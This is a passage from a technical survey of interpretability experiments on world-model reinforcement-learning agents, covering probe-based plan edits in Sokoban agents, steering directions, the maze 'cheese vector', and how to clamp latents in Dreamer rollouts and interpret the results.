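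Linear readouts, called probes, are trained to predict the agent's future from this memory. For each square, one probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and another predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either probe can also predict "never". Each possible prediction has its own vector of 32 numbers, and adding that vector to a square's memory raises the probe's score for that prediction.

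To test whether these vectors affect behavior, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long solution. The agent normally takes the short one. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent can walk to the boxes by either of two paths. In Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes are already next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth along either of two routes. The researchers designed 25 levels of each type and made eight versions of each by rotating and reflecting it, giving 200 per type.

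The researchers added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route at every step. They also added a direction vector to the square at the start of the long route, and kept adding it until the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. An edit succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors of similar size from randomly initialized probes. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five probes, with standard deviations in parentheses.

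| Layer edited | Agent-Shortcut, trained probe | Agent-Shortcut, random | Box-Shortcut, trained probe | Box-Shortcut, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6 (0.5) | 33.7 (32.7) | 56.2 (1.4) | 31.5 (13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1 (1.9) | 29.8 (36.8) | 72.7 (1.1) | 30.9 (25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8 (0.0) | 27.8 (37.9) | 80.6 (2.4) | 4.1 (5.4) |

The trained vectors did better in every layer, and they can't have succeeded just by confusing the agent, because it still had to solve the level. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the plan the probes decoded from the agent also switched to the longer option within four steps.

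The random vectors worked surprisingly often, but the large standard deviations mean that some worked far better than others, so a baseline from only one random vector could have been very misleading. Disturbing the squares of the short route may sometimes be enough to divert the agent. In line with this, leaving out the "never" vectors reduced success much more in Agent-Shortcut levels than in Box-Shortcut levels.

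Weak edits had too little effect. Very strong edits also failed, which Bush and colleagues attribute to pushing the memory outside its normal distribution. Editing more squares of the long route helped when the edits were weak and hurt when they were strong.

They also tested whether edits could improve the agent's play. In another 200 levels, a box stands at the entrance to a corridor, next to a target. Pushing it straight onto the target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent solved none of these levels unless it had extra time to compute before moving. With the right vectors added to its memory, it solved levels it otherwise failed. The results varied by layer. In layer 2, a vector for the agent stepping into the corridor was highly successful, but a vector for pushing the box aside did no better than random ones.

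### Harder levels and shorter edits

The levels with two routes were built to allow one particular alternative. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested edits to the same type of agent on difficult standard levels. They made the smallest change that raised the probe's score for the chosen direction to a target value, and set its scores for the other answers to zero.

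With the probe for box directions, 49.3% of edits made the agent push the box in the chosen direction. In many of the failures, that push would obviously have ruined the level. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without such a deadlock, the rate was 82.5%. Edits using the probe for the agent's own direction succeeded only 7.1% and 20.7% of the time on the same two measures, even though that probe predicted the agent's movements fairly well, with an F1 score of 72.3 out of 100. Editing information in memory through a probe may therefore have little effect on the agent's action, even when the probe can read that information.

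When the researchers stopped making edits that favored a worse plan, the agent usually found a better one and followed it. They suggest this may be because they edited only the square that the box, target or agent currently occupied, while the memory of other squares still contained contradictory information. The Sokoban agents took the long routes while the researchers kept repeating the edits, and the effect of such edits may vanish soon after they stop, so a one-shot edit to h may not last.

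Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a way to edit the plan without probes. A channel is one of the 32 numbers stored for each square, taken across the whole board. In 59 of the agent's 96 channels, which they call path channels, a high value on a square means that a box or the agent will later move from there in a particular direction.

One way to test whether an agent needs to remember the information in selected channels is to zero what those channels carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them. This removes long-term memory but keeps the values closer to normal than zeroing the channels outright. In one experiment, doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The difference is not just due to the number of channels, because doing it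 to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered the rate by 41.3%.

They then changed channel values to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take, and tested this on 10,000 steps.

| Channels edited | Success |
| --- | --- |
| Next action, pooled over the board | 99.7% |
| Next action, stored at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement | 88.1% |
| Box movement only | 86.3% |
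| Agent movement only | 53.2% |

The most successful edits, those to the next-action channels, provide the least evidence about memory. These channels hold mainly short-term information and lie just before the output, so changing them is close to changing the action itself. Similarly, an edit to h in a Dreamer agent could push the actor strongly toward one action without changing anything the agent remembers.

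### What carries over to Dreamer

The Sokoban edits were possible because the agent's memory is laid out like a map of the board. An experimenter therefore knows where to change the plan for a given square, and the same vector works on every square. Bush and colleagues found that probes reading a 3-by-3 patch of memory did hardly better than probes reading a single square, so most of the information was local. *3D-R2N2* (2016), which uses a similar type of memory to reconstruct objects from images, explains that only neighboring units affect a given unit's next value in a convolutional memory, whereas every unit can in an ordinary recurrent network.

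Dreamer's h is a flat vector with no entries reserved for the top-left square. An experimenter would have to use data to find a direction for "box at the top left, going right", and editing h along that direction could also change how h represents the rest of the board.

The DRC's memory and Dreamer's h may also store different information. The DRC's memory is trained on reward, and a plan helps the agent obtain reward. Dreamer's h is trained mainly to support predictions, and the world model receives the actions as inputs. *DreamLander* (2026), which trains a planetary lander with an agent based on DreamerV3, notes that the world model stays fixed while the actor and critic train. This setup doesn't require h to store the agent's future moves, so finding a plan in a DRC is weak evidence that a Dreamer agent has one.

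The experimental design transfers more easily. A Dreamer agent could also face levels with two workable routes, where an edit succeeds if the agent takes the intended one. This is a stricter test than checking whether the action changed at all. The experimenter would need several random edits of matching size for comparison, and would need to keep observing the agent after the last edit to see whether the effect persists.

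### When a changed action is evidence about memory

If some history could produce the edited h, a change in the agent's action shows that the agent uses something in its memory. Otherwise, the experimenter learns only how the network responds to an artificial input.

The clearest case for editing h is two histories that end with the same image. Suppose the fork looks the same in both versions of the maze in which Déletang and colleagues used grass or sand as the cue. Copying h from the grass run into the sand run before the model samples z then gives exactly the state of the grass run. But the edit isn't needed to show that memory matters, because the unedited runs already have the same image. If the actor's probabilities differ between them when the random draws match, the difference must come from h.

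Editing h becomes useful when the images differ between runs. In the actual experiment, the agents walked along different sides of the corridor after grass and after sand, so the view at the fork could also indicate which way to go. Copying h from one run to the other makes the memory conflict with the view. Editing is also needed to find out whether h affects the actor directly or through z, and which part of h matters.

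A donor run's h contains everything the agent remembers from that run, including the cue, its route and how long it has been walking. If copying h into another run changes the agent's action, this shows that the agent uses memory, but not that it uses its memory of the cue. As a control, the experimenter can also copy h from other runs with the *same* cue. If these donors change the agent's turn in 10% of cases and donors with the opposite cue change it in 70%, the additional 60 percentage points come from the cue or something that varies with it. Choosing donors with similar routes and timing makes the cue itself the more likely explanation.

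If editing h doesn't change the action, the agent may not need the memory yet. An agent halfway down the corridor walks forward whichever way it will later turn, so the experimenter should follow the run to the fork. The original cue may also remain in z if the edit comes after z is sampled, and the next memory update can then put the cue back into h.

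## Adding and subtracting latent directions

Copying a state from another run brings over everything that state contains. An experimenter who wants to change one feature and keep the rest can add a vector to the current state instead:

```
s' = s + α v
```

Here s is the part of the state under study, such as h or the logits of z. The vector v is a direction that stands for a feature, such as an obstacle on the left, and α sets the strength of the edit. A negative α subtracts the feature.

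Language-model researchers call this technique steering. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a hidden state as a function g of the input x and a feature f, plus noise, and describes steering as an attempt to approximate the effect of changing f. One vector can do this for all inputs only if

```
g(x, f = 1) - g(x, f = 0) ≈ v      for every input x
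```

The feature must have the same direction in every state, but a network need not represent it that way. If it uses different entries for obstacles in different places, moving an obstacle one step left requires a different change in each place.

### Building a direction

All the usual ways of obtaining v rely on this assumption, and some add others.

| Direction | How to compute it | What must hold for it to work in a new state |
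| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched difference | subtract two states that differ only in the feature | the new state needs the same change as that pair |
| Mean of matched differences | average the differences over many such pairs | the differences point in nearly the same direction |
| Difference of group means | average the states with the feature and those without it, then subtract | also, the groups differ on average only in the feature |
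| Probe weights | fit a linear readout of the feature and use its weights as v | also, the direction that reads the feature is the one that changes it |
| Low-rank basis | find the few directions that best reproduce many matched differences, then combine them | the change stays within those directions, and the experimenter can predict how much of each it needs |

*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) uses the mean of matched differences as a baseline. To steer toward several behaviors at once, it adds a weighted sum of their vectors, so the order of the behaviors doesn't matter.

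The length of the mean difference is a quick test of whether the differences point the same way. The mean of 100 differences of length 1 has length 1 if they all do, but only about 0.1 if their directions are unrelated.

In a Dreamer agent, re-encoding one edited frame gives a matched difference in the logits of z but none in h, because the model computes h before it encodes the frame. To get a difference in h, the experimenter has to replay two histories, one with the feature and one without.

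A small example shows how the methods can give different results. Suppose a state has two entries. The first is the scene's brightness, plus 1 if there is an obstacle, and the second is the brightness alone. Scenes with an obstacle are 0.5 brighter on average.

Two matched scenes have the same brightness, so their latent vectors differ by (1, 0). The group means differ by (1.5, 0.5) because the groups also differ in brightness. A probe with weights (1, -1) can recover the obstacle exactly by subtracting the second entry from the first. Adding half of the weight vector raises the probe's output by 1 but also lowers the second entry, which is the brightness.

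Suppose an actor ignores obstacles, and its log-odds of going right are three times the brightness. The brightness starts at 0, so P(right) is 0.50.

| Vector added | Change in obstacle | Change in brightness | P(right) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matched difference, (1, 0) | +1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Difference of group means, (1.5, 0.5) | +1 | +0.5 | 0.82 |
| Half the probe weights, (0.5, -0.5) | +1 | -0.5 | 0.18 |

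The group means wrongly suggest that an obstacle makes this actor go right, and the probe wrongly suggests that it makes the actor go left. If adding a direction shifts the actor's choice, the actor is sensitive to that direction. The shift is evidence about the named feature only if adding the direction changes little else that the state encodes.

A change in the actor's output is only weak evidence that v represents the intended feature. For a small edit, the change in the actor's log-odds is approximately α times the dot product of v with the gradient of the log-odds, and few directions make that product exactly zero. Norm-matched random edits show how large a shift an arbitrary direction causes, but they wouldn't have revealed the confusion with brightness. To detect that, the experimenter needs to read out other features before and after the edit, or compare the edited state with one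 from a real image in which only the obstacle differs.

### Why logits can be added and one-hot codes cannot

A direction can be added directly to h, although a large α can push entries outside the range the recurrent network can produce. A direction can also be added to the Gaussian z of the first Dreamer, but not to the categorical z of later versions, because each of its variables is a one-hot vector.

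For a single one-hot variable with three classes, the difference between a state in class 2 and a state in class 1 is (-1, 1, 0). Adding it to another state in class 1 gives (0, 1, 0), the valid code for class 2, but adding it to a state in class 3 gives (-1, 1, 1), which is not a valid code. A difference of group means can also produce invalid codes, because averaging one-hot vectors gives class frequencies. If the means differ by (-0.3, 0.4, -0.1), adding that difference to a state in class 1 gives (0.7, 0.4, -0.1), which is not one-hot and has a negative entry.

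Logits can take any real values, so adding a vector to them always gives valid logits. If d_i is the amount added to logit i, the new probabilities are

```
p'_i = p_i · exp(d_i) / Σ_j p_j · exp(d_j)
```

Suppose the three probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the experimenter adds 2 to the second logit. This multiplies the second probability by e², or about 7.39, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1:

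```
before        0.70      0.20      0.10      total 1.00
multiplied    0.70      1.48      0.10      total 2.28
after         0.31      0.65      0.04      total 1.00
```

The 1% uniform mixture in DreamerV3 changes each of these results by less than half a percentage point. The model then samples a class as usual, so the actor still receives a one-hot code.

The same addition multiplies the odds of class 2 by 7.39 in every state, but the change in probability depends on the probability before the addition.

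| Probability of class 2 before | After adding 2 | After subtracting 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.001 |
| 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 0.985 | 0.55 |

When the starting probability is 0.20, adding the direction raises it by 45 percentage points and subtracting the direction lowers it by 17. At 0.90, subtracting has the larger effect. A feature can therefore have the same direction in every state's logits while the edit changes the sampled code often in some states and rarely in others. Averaging over all states would hide this difference, so it makes sense to report the effect separately for states where the feature was already present.

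Adding the same number to all the logits of a categorical variable doesn't change its probabilities. Before measuring a direction's length, the experimenter should therefore take the direction's entries for each variable and subtract their mean. Otherwise, on average, one sixteenth of the squared length of a norm-matched random edit to a 16-class variable would have no effect.

Vakalis found a task variable in the logits that simple readouts of h and of the sampled code missed, which is another reason to fit directions to the logits. But training does not force the posterior's logits to match the prior's, so a direction fitted to one set needs testing on the other.

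### The cheese vector

An early experiment with directions in a reinforcement-learning agent did measure behavior. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a convolutional network that navigates mazes from images and has no world model. During training, each maze had a piece of cheese somewhere in its top-right 5-by-5 corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

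The researchers ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, with the agent at its starting square both times. They subtracted one set of activations from the other at a layer about halfway through the network. The layer has 128 channels of 16 by 16 values. They called this matched difference the cheese vector and subtracted it from the network's activations wherever the agent was in the maze, so the experiment also tested whether a direction computed at one position works at others.

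Across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability of moving toward the cheese at "decision squares", where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. Adding the vector had no effect. The network may already have responded to the cheese as strongly as it could, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

Mini and colleagues also compared subtracting the vector with removing the cheese from the image, which the subtraction was supposed to imitate. In many mazes, both had the same effect on the agent's behavior, which is good evidence that the vector is specific to the cheese. In a few mazes the effects differed, so the vector contains something else or misses part of how the network uses the cheese.

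The direction varied with the state, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. This estimate comes from examples, not a systematic count. The vector represents cheese at a particular location rather than cheese in general, which fits the structure of the layer, where each channel is a map of the maze. The researchers identified 11 channels by inspection that track the cheese's position.

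Tests on those 11 channels show how to measure specificity. The researchers copied in the channels' values from other mazes and counted how often the most likely move at the decision square changed. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behavior mainly through the cheese's position, but other differences between mazes also have a small effect.

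The researchers built a second vector by editing a maze so that its path reached higher into the top-right corner, then subtracting the original maze's activations from the edited maze's. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to. In an example maze, adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

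Repeating this with Dreamer would involve two further difficulties. First, Dreamer's h and logits are not laid out as a map, so there may be no simple relation between the directions for cheese in neighboring squares. Second, the maze network processes each image afresh, but Dreamer carries a vector added to its state into later steps. If the experimenter adds the vector at every step, the effects can accumulate.

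### Velocity edits in a model of two colliding objects

Liu and Chen carried out the most thorough test of direction edits in a recurrent world model. Their model predicts the motion of two discs that bounce off each other and the walls of a square arena. It receives noisy positions and velocities rather than images. Its 192-dimensional state resembles an RSSM's, with recurrent parts and components from prior and posterior networks, but the model does no sampling. It uses the posterior component when an object is visible and the prior component otherwise. The model has no actor, and every action in the experiments was zero, so the results concern only predictions.

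The edits changed one velocity component of one disc at step 7. To check that the model could handle such a change, Liu and Chen first edited the observation, passed it through the model's normal update, and let the model run forward. Its predictions passed their accuracy tests. As expected, adding the full difference between the edited and unedited hidden states to the unedited state gave the same predictions.

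To build a smaller edit, they collected 1,024 such differences for each trained model and used a singular value decomposition to find the r directions that best reproduce them. An experimenter who wants a new edit doesn't have its true difference, so they also fitted a formula for the coefficients:

```
c  = W x + b          x = requested velocity change and current positions and velocities
s' = s + U c          U = the r directions; added once
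```

The formula is linear in x apart from the constant b, so the part of the edit that depends on the request is the same vector in every state, and the current state only adds a correction that doesn't depend on the request. This makes the test a nearly direct check of the assumption that a feature has one direction.

After the addition, the model ran on its own for 12 steps. A test case passed only if the edited velocity was right, the other velocities and positions were unchanged at the moment of the edit, and the 12 steps matched a simulator, among other conditions. Liu and Chen scored cases with no collision separately from cases where the original path included a collision and the edit changed what followed. A model had to pass at least 80% of 256 cases in each group, as well as tests on typical errors and controls.

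Liu and Chen found that one or two directions were not enough. Four was the smallest number they tried that worked in at least two of three development models. The edit changes four velocity components, two for each disc, so four directions would be expected if each component had its own. However, Liu and Chen do not assign physical meanings to the directions.

They then froze the procedure and applied it to three newly trained models, with these results:

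| New model | Cases passed, no collision | Cases passed, collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% |

The velocity edits passed in two of the three cases, which met the target set in advance. Random edits of the same size passed in none. Edits aimed at the wrong disc or made at the wrong time also failed to reproduce the result, so the effect was specific to the intended edits.

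The directions also worked at nearby time steps. Liu and Chen used the directions and formula from step 7 at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9 without refitting, and two of three models passed at each step. But each model needed its own directions, since separately trained networks arrange their states differently.

This result is less surprising because the model was trained to continue from sudden velocity changes of the kind tested, which appeared in half of the training sequences. A Dreamer agent learns from ordinary play and may handle a sudden change less well.

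#### Where the edit goes

After one step, only about 2 to 3% of the edit's effect is still in the four directions. If the effect spread evenly over all 192 dimensions of the state, about 2.1% would remain there. The four directions are convenient for starting an edit, but the model doesn't store velocity in them. Subtracting the same vector a step later would not undo the edit.

#### Adding two edits together

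Liu and Chen also tested changing the horizontal and vertical velocity of the same disc at once, using the directions and formula they had fitted to single changes. They tested each model on 101 new cases, and the table gives the median over three models trained only on single changes.

| Edit | Cases passed |
| --- | --- |
| Edited observation, normal update | 97.0% |
| True difference, reduced to the four directions | 94.1% |
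| Coefficients from the formula | 90.1% |

Reducing the true difference to four directions cost about 3 percentage points, and predicting the coefficients cost another 4.

The formula adds the two requested changes by construction, but the model's own response to both changes together differs from the sum of its responses to each one alone. Liu and Chen compared the two using a measure that is 0 when they are equal and 2 when they are opposite, and found a median of 0.62. For two vectors of the same length, that corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees. Directions can therefore combine well enough to produce the right future even when the resulting state differs from the one a real observation would create.

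#### The failed position edit

The same method did not work for position. Liu and Chen moved one disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 along one axis and built a matching low-rank edit. In all three development models, the edited runs passed the raw test of prediction accuracy, but so did runs with a random edit of the same size and runs with no edit. The comparison with edits to the wrong disc also failed in every model.

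The shifts may have been too small for the test. It divides position errors by typical spreads of 0.56 to 0.69, so a constant shift of 0.20 over 12 steps produces a root-mean-square error of only 0.10 to 0.13 across the eight positions and velocities. The velocity test allowed an error of 0.29 in cases without a collision. If the position test had a similar limit, ignoring the requested shift would have been accurate enough to pass. Ignoring a velocity edit is less likely to pass because the resulting position error grows with each step. The largest edit, a speed change of 0.264, changes a disc's position by about 0.79 over the 12 steps.

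Despite this failure, the model may still encode position, and a different position edit might work. But without the unedited run, the edit would have appeared to succeed in all three models. An experiment on an actor can mislead in the same way, because a swerve after adding the obstacle direction is not evidence that the edit had an effect if the agent would have swerved anyway.

### Shifts along probe directions

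*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) used the weights of linear probes as directions in IRIS and DIAMOND, two models that learn to predict video games. IRIS divides each image into 16 discrete tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer, while DIAMOND generates images by diffusion. Neither has Dreamer's recurrent state. Zhang fitted the probes to both models on Breakout and Pong, with 10,000 frames per game.

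In Breakout, the best probes recovered the paddle's position almost perfectly in both IRIS and DIAMOND. They explained 85% of the variance in the ball's horizontal position in IRIS and 81% in DIAMOND, but just under 60% of the variance in its vertical position. Small neural networks did only slightly better in most cases, so Zhang concludes that the models represent these variables approximately linearly.

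Zhang reports edits to the sixth of the ten transformer layers in IRIS, on Breakout. Zhang added the normalized probe weights, multiplied by α, and used the KL divergence to measure how much the probabilities of the next tokens changed. The divergence grew with the size of α, with correlations of about 0.97 for the ball's two coordinates and for the paddle. Zhang takes this to confirm that the model uses these representations.

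The correlation is weak evidence for that, because almost any direction would produce it. For small edits, the KL divergence grows with the square of α along every direction that affects the output. If α takes evenly spaced values from zero upward, its correlation with its own square is about 0.97. Zhang reports no comparison with random directions, and the divergence measures only how much the prediction changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the way the probe direction implied.

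At α = 40, editing along the paddle direction changed the predictions by 0.033 nats, while editing along the ball directions changed them by about 0.002. Zhang suggests that the model relies more on the paddle's position than on the ball's. The paddle direction might also disturb more unrelated information. Reading out the other variables after each edit would help to tell these explanations apart.

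*RolloutFaith* reports that mean-difference and probe editors had only weak effects on DreamerV3's later predictions. It also cites feedback steering, which applies its correction repeatedly rather than once.

### A direction that moves two things

The blogger orikabeli measured specificity directly in *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*. The model, LeWorldModel, has 15 million parameters and learns to predict its own encoding of the next frame. It has no RSSM or actor. In the task, an arm pushes a T-shaped block across a flat surface.

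orikabeli trained small networks to read the positions of the arm and the block and the block's angle from the model's encoding. For each edit on ten test frames, the score compared how far the intended quantity moved with how far the others did. Directions from ridge regression, the same kind of probe that Zhang used, moved the arm by 60 to 340 pixels and left the rest of the scene coherent. A difference of group means was less selective, moving the target only about twice as much as everything else. orikabeli notes that work on language models has found the opposite, with differences of means doing as well as probes or better. So the ranking of methods does not carry over reliably from one kind of model to another.

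A feature's information can also lie along many directions. When orikabeli removed the arm's probe direction from the encoding and fitted a new probe to the remainder, the new probe still worked. It took about 21 rounds to remove everything a probe could read. Subtracting one direction may therefore leave much of the feature's information in place, and an actor that doesn't respond to the subtraction may be using what remains.

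Being able to read a feature was not enough to edit it selectively. In the first of the encoder's 12 layers, a linear probe explained 73% of the variance in the block's position, but edits were hardly more selective than random ones until about the tenth layer.

With every method, each direction that shifted the block's horizontal position also shifted the arm's by nearly as much. orikabeli's explanation is that the block moves only when the arm pushes it, so the model never had to represent the two separately.

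A Dreamer agent collects its own training data, so its policy can create correlations of the same kind. If it plays Pong well, its paddle is usually level with the ball, and adding a direction for the ball's height may also raise the encoded height of the paddle. If this changes the action, the actor may be responding to either the ball or the paddle. Using the simulator to move only the ball would give matched pairs without this correlation. But if the encoder itself links the two heights, even those pairs will give a direction that changes both. For this case, orikabeli proposes training the encoder further on scenes where the objects' positions are independent.

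## Holding a latent fixed across an imagined rollout

A clamp imposes the same value at every imagined step, so the edited feature can't fade as it may after a one-shot edit. This is useful for testing what the model predicts if a feature persists, such as an obstacle that remains on the left for the next 15 steps. A clamp can't show whether the model would have kept the obstacle there on its own. Liu and Chen could test this because they made their edit only once.

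No one appears to have published an experiment that clamps part of a Dreamer agent's state across an imagined rollout. *RolloutFaith* reviews earlier work on editing world models and lists no such experiment. WorldModelLens has the tools for one, since it can run a hook over a range of steps. For now, the case for the method rests on Dreamer's equations, studies of unclamped rollouts, and experiments with other models.

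### Four forms of clamp

Write τ for an imagined step. Each form changes the line of the rollout that produces z_τ, or corrects the state s_τ right after the model computes it:

```
all of z            z_τ = v
some variables      z_τ,i = v_i  for the held variables
                    z_τ,j ~ p(z_τ,j | h_τ)  for the others
one direction       s_τ ← s_τ + (c - uᵀ s_τ) u        u has length 1
through the image   x_τ = edit(decode(h_τ, z_τ))
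                    z_τ ~ q(z_τ | h_τ, x_τ)
```

Fixing all of z to a constant v removes the prior from the rollout. The next memory depends only on the previous memory, v and the action, so the actor's choices are the only source of randomness. This is too coarse for studying one feature because, in Pong for example, it would hold the paddles and the score in place along with the ball.

Fixing a few categorical variables lets the others respond, but only from the next step. DreamerV3 samples its variables independently once it has computed h_τ, so holding one doesn't affect the others at that step. If two variables encode the obstacle and the experimenter holds only one, the other is still sampled from the memory's prediction. It can start to become consistent with the held variable one step later, after the held value has updated the memory.

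In the projection formula for one direction u, uᵀs is the amount of the feature currently in the state s, and c is the amount the experimenter wants. The formula adds (c − uᵀs)u to the state, which changes nothing perpendicular to u. For example, if s = (1, 2), u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 3, the current amount is 2.2, so the formula adds 0.8u and gives (1.48, 2.64), where the amount is 3. Setting c = 0 removes the state's component along u.

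Adding a fixed vector at every step differs from clamping because the additions accumulate. If the model retains 90% of the feature from one step to the next and we add one unit per step, the total added amount approaches ten units, while clamping holds the feature at c.

The direction that best reads a feature may differ from the one that changes it. With a readout w and an edit direction v, the correction becomes

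```
s_τ ← s_τ + v (c - wᵀ s_τ) / (wᵀ v)
```

which sets the readout to c by moving along v. Both formulas work for h, for logits and for the Gaussian z of the first Dreamer. They don't work for one-hot codes, and if the experimenter clamps logits, the sampled class can still vary.

The experimenter can also hold a feature such as an obstacle fixed through the image, by decoding the imagined state, painting the obstacle into the image, and encoding the result at each step. The obstacle then stays in the image, while its latent code can change with the predicted view. This method needs a decoder, which R2-Dreamer and NE-Dreamer lack. It also replaces the prior with the posterior at every step and gives the encoder predicted images, although the encoder was trained on real ones. A suitable control is a rollout that decodes and re-encodes at every step without painting anything. Any difference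 between this control and an ordinary rollout comes from the decoding and re-encoding.

### The memory keeps changing

Holding z fixed doesn't fix the whole state, because h keeps updating in response to the held value. In the toy agent, holding z at 1 raised the probability of going right from 0.73 toward 0.95 as h updated. In DreamerV3, the effect of a single edit persisted in h through 24 steps, and a clamp feeds the held value into h again at every step.

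Suppose the action is constant as well. The memory then receives the same input at every step, and if its updates shrink differences, it approaches a value h* that satisfies

```
h* = f(h*, v, a)
```

When the latent code and the action are both held fixed, the recurrent state moves toward that of an agent that has received the same code and taken the same action forever. How close it gets during a rollout depends on the GRU's update gates. If the candidate values stay constant, an entry with a gate of 0.2 covers 96.5% of the distance to its candidate in 15 steps, while an entry with a gate of 0.05 covers 54%. If the code represents an obstacle, some entries therefore end the rollout as if the obstacle had been there for a long time, and others still mostly reflect the real history.

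A constant edit describes a different situation at each step. For example, if the edit adds an obstacle, the obstacle has just appeared at the first step but has been there the whole time by the fifteenth. If the agent has been driving forward throughout, an obstacle that stays at a constant distance must be moving at the agent's speed, which may never have happened in training.

The experimenter can watch for this by recording the prior's probability for the held value at each step, just before imposing it. If the probability rises, the memory has come to predict the feature, but if it stays low, the model's dynamics still favor other values. The product of these probabilities indicates how often the feature would have lasted without the clamp. With a probability of 0.9 at each of 15 steps, it would have lasted in about 21% of rollouts, compared with about one in 33,000 at a probability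 of 0.5.

Clamping a latent can give different results from selecting unclamped rollouts in which it happens to stay fixed. Suppose that, according to the model, an obstacle usually stays on the left only when the agent stands still. Most of the selected rollouts will show a stationary agent, but the clamped rollouts will show the agent at all speeds, because the experimenter keeps the obstacle there regardless. Clamping is therefore the way to estimate what would happen if something held the obstacle in place, while selection shows what usually accompanies an obstacle that stays. An experimenter who has only clamped rollouts can still estimate what selection would show by weighting each rollout by its product of probabilities, a method called likelihood weighting.

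### Replayed actions or a responding actor

The rollout also needs actions. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) calls a rollout open-loop if it follows a predefined action sequence and closed-loop if the policy chooses each action from the current imagined state. Dreamer trains its actor on closed-loop rollouts.

When both rollouts replay the same actions, any difference between the clamped and unclamped rollouts comes from the model's predictions. When the actor chooses actions during each rollout, the difference also includes the change in its actions and the predicted effects of that change. Three rollouts are enough to separate these contributions. The rewards below are invented for illustration.

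| Rollout | Actions | Predicted reward over 15 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unclamped | chosen by the actor | 10 |
| Clamped | replayed from the unclamped rollout | 4 |
| Clamped | chosen by the actor | 7 |

Here the model predicts that the obstacle would reduce the return by 6 if the agent carried on as before, and that the actor's response would recover 3. The closed-loop pair alone would show only a loss of 3, which could also come from a minor obstacle and an actor that ignores it.

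Replayed actions fit the imagined state less well as the rollout continues. Berger and colleagues used open-loop rollouts partly because this mismatch produces unfamiliar combinations of state and action. Clamping a latent makes the mismatch worse. The experimenter can track it through the actor's probability for each replayed action, which falls toward the minimum set by the 1% mixture when the actor would almost never choose that action.

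To keep shared noise matched, the clamped rollout should still draw the random number for each held variable and then discard it.

### Reading off rewards and values

The reward head, the continue head and the critic each produce an output at every clamped step. For a rollout of H steps, the experimenter can combine them into an estimated return:

```
G = Σ_{k=0..H-1} γ^k C_k r_k  +  γ^H C_H v_H        C_k = c_0 c_1 ... c_{k-1},  C_0 = 1
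```

where r_k is the predicted reward, C_k the predicted probability that the episode is still going at step k, and v_H the critic's estimate for the last state.

The last term, v_H, is misleading in a clamped rollout because the critic learned from trajectories without a clamp, so it estimates what follows if the clamp ends at step H. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, a constant reward and no chance of the episode ending, this term makes up 95.6% of G, and the 15 predicted rewards make up the other 4.4%. The experimenter should therefore report the summed rewards and the final value separately. The critic's output at the first clamped step has the same limitation, since the state contains no information that the clamp will continue.

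If the held code normally occurs when the agent picks up a coin, the reward head may predict a coin's worth of reward at all 15 steps. To check for this, the experimenter can give the held code only to the recurrent network and compute the reward from an ordinary sample of the prior. Any change in predicted reward that remains must have come through the recurrent network's memory.

### Why a clamped rollout doesn't explain an action

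It is tempting to clamp a feature, see the imagined future get worse, and conclude that the agent swerved to avoid that future. For Dreamer this doesn't follow. The argument has four premises:

1. At step t, the deployed agent samples its action from π(a | h_t, z_t).
2. With the weights fixed, h_t and z_t depend only on the observations so far, the earlier actions and the random draws.
3. A rollout that starts from (h_t, z_t) computes later states, and none of them feeds back into h_t, z_t or the actor.
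4. If changing something cannot change the probability of an action, the change cannot by itself reveal why the agent chose that action.

Clamping a latent from step t+1 onward doesn't change the probability of any action at step t, so the clamp alone can't show why the agent chose its action at that step.

The first premise is a fact about how people run the agent. For example, *Understanding the limits of latent world models* evaluates DreamerV3 by sampling from its learned actor. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, classes the Dreamer family as "background planning", in which the policy trains on imagined trajectories. The second and third premises follow from the equations.

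The fourth claim is the disputable one. The actor learned from billions of imagined rollouts, so those rollouts help explain its behavior. For example, it may swerve now because swerving raised the return in rollouts with obstacles. But a rollout that an experimenter generates from the finished agent was not part of that training, and neither was its clamped version. Such a rollout can suggest hypotheses about training because it may resemble the experience that taught the actor to swerve.

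The actor could also have learned to look ahead internally, as the Sokoban agents seem to. If so, that computation happens in the networks that produce h_t, z_t and the action, and running a separate rollout doesn't affect it, whether or not the latent is clamped.

The argument covers only clamps that start after the action. A clamp that applies at step t can change the action at that step, but a one-shot edit at t would have the same effect, and the later steps add no further evidence about that action.

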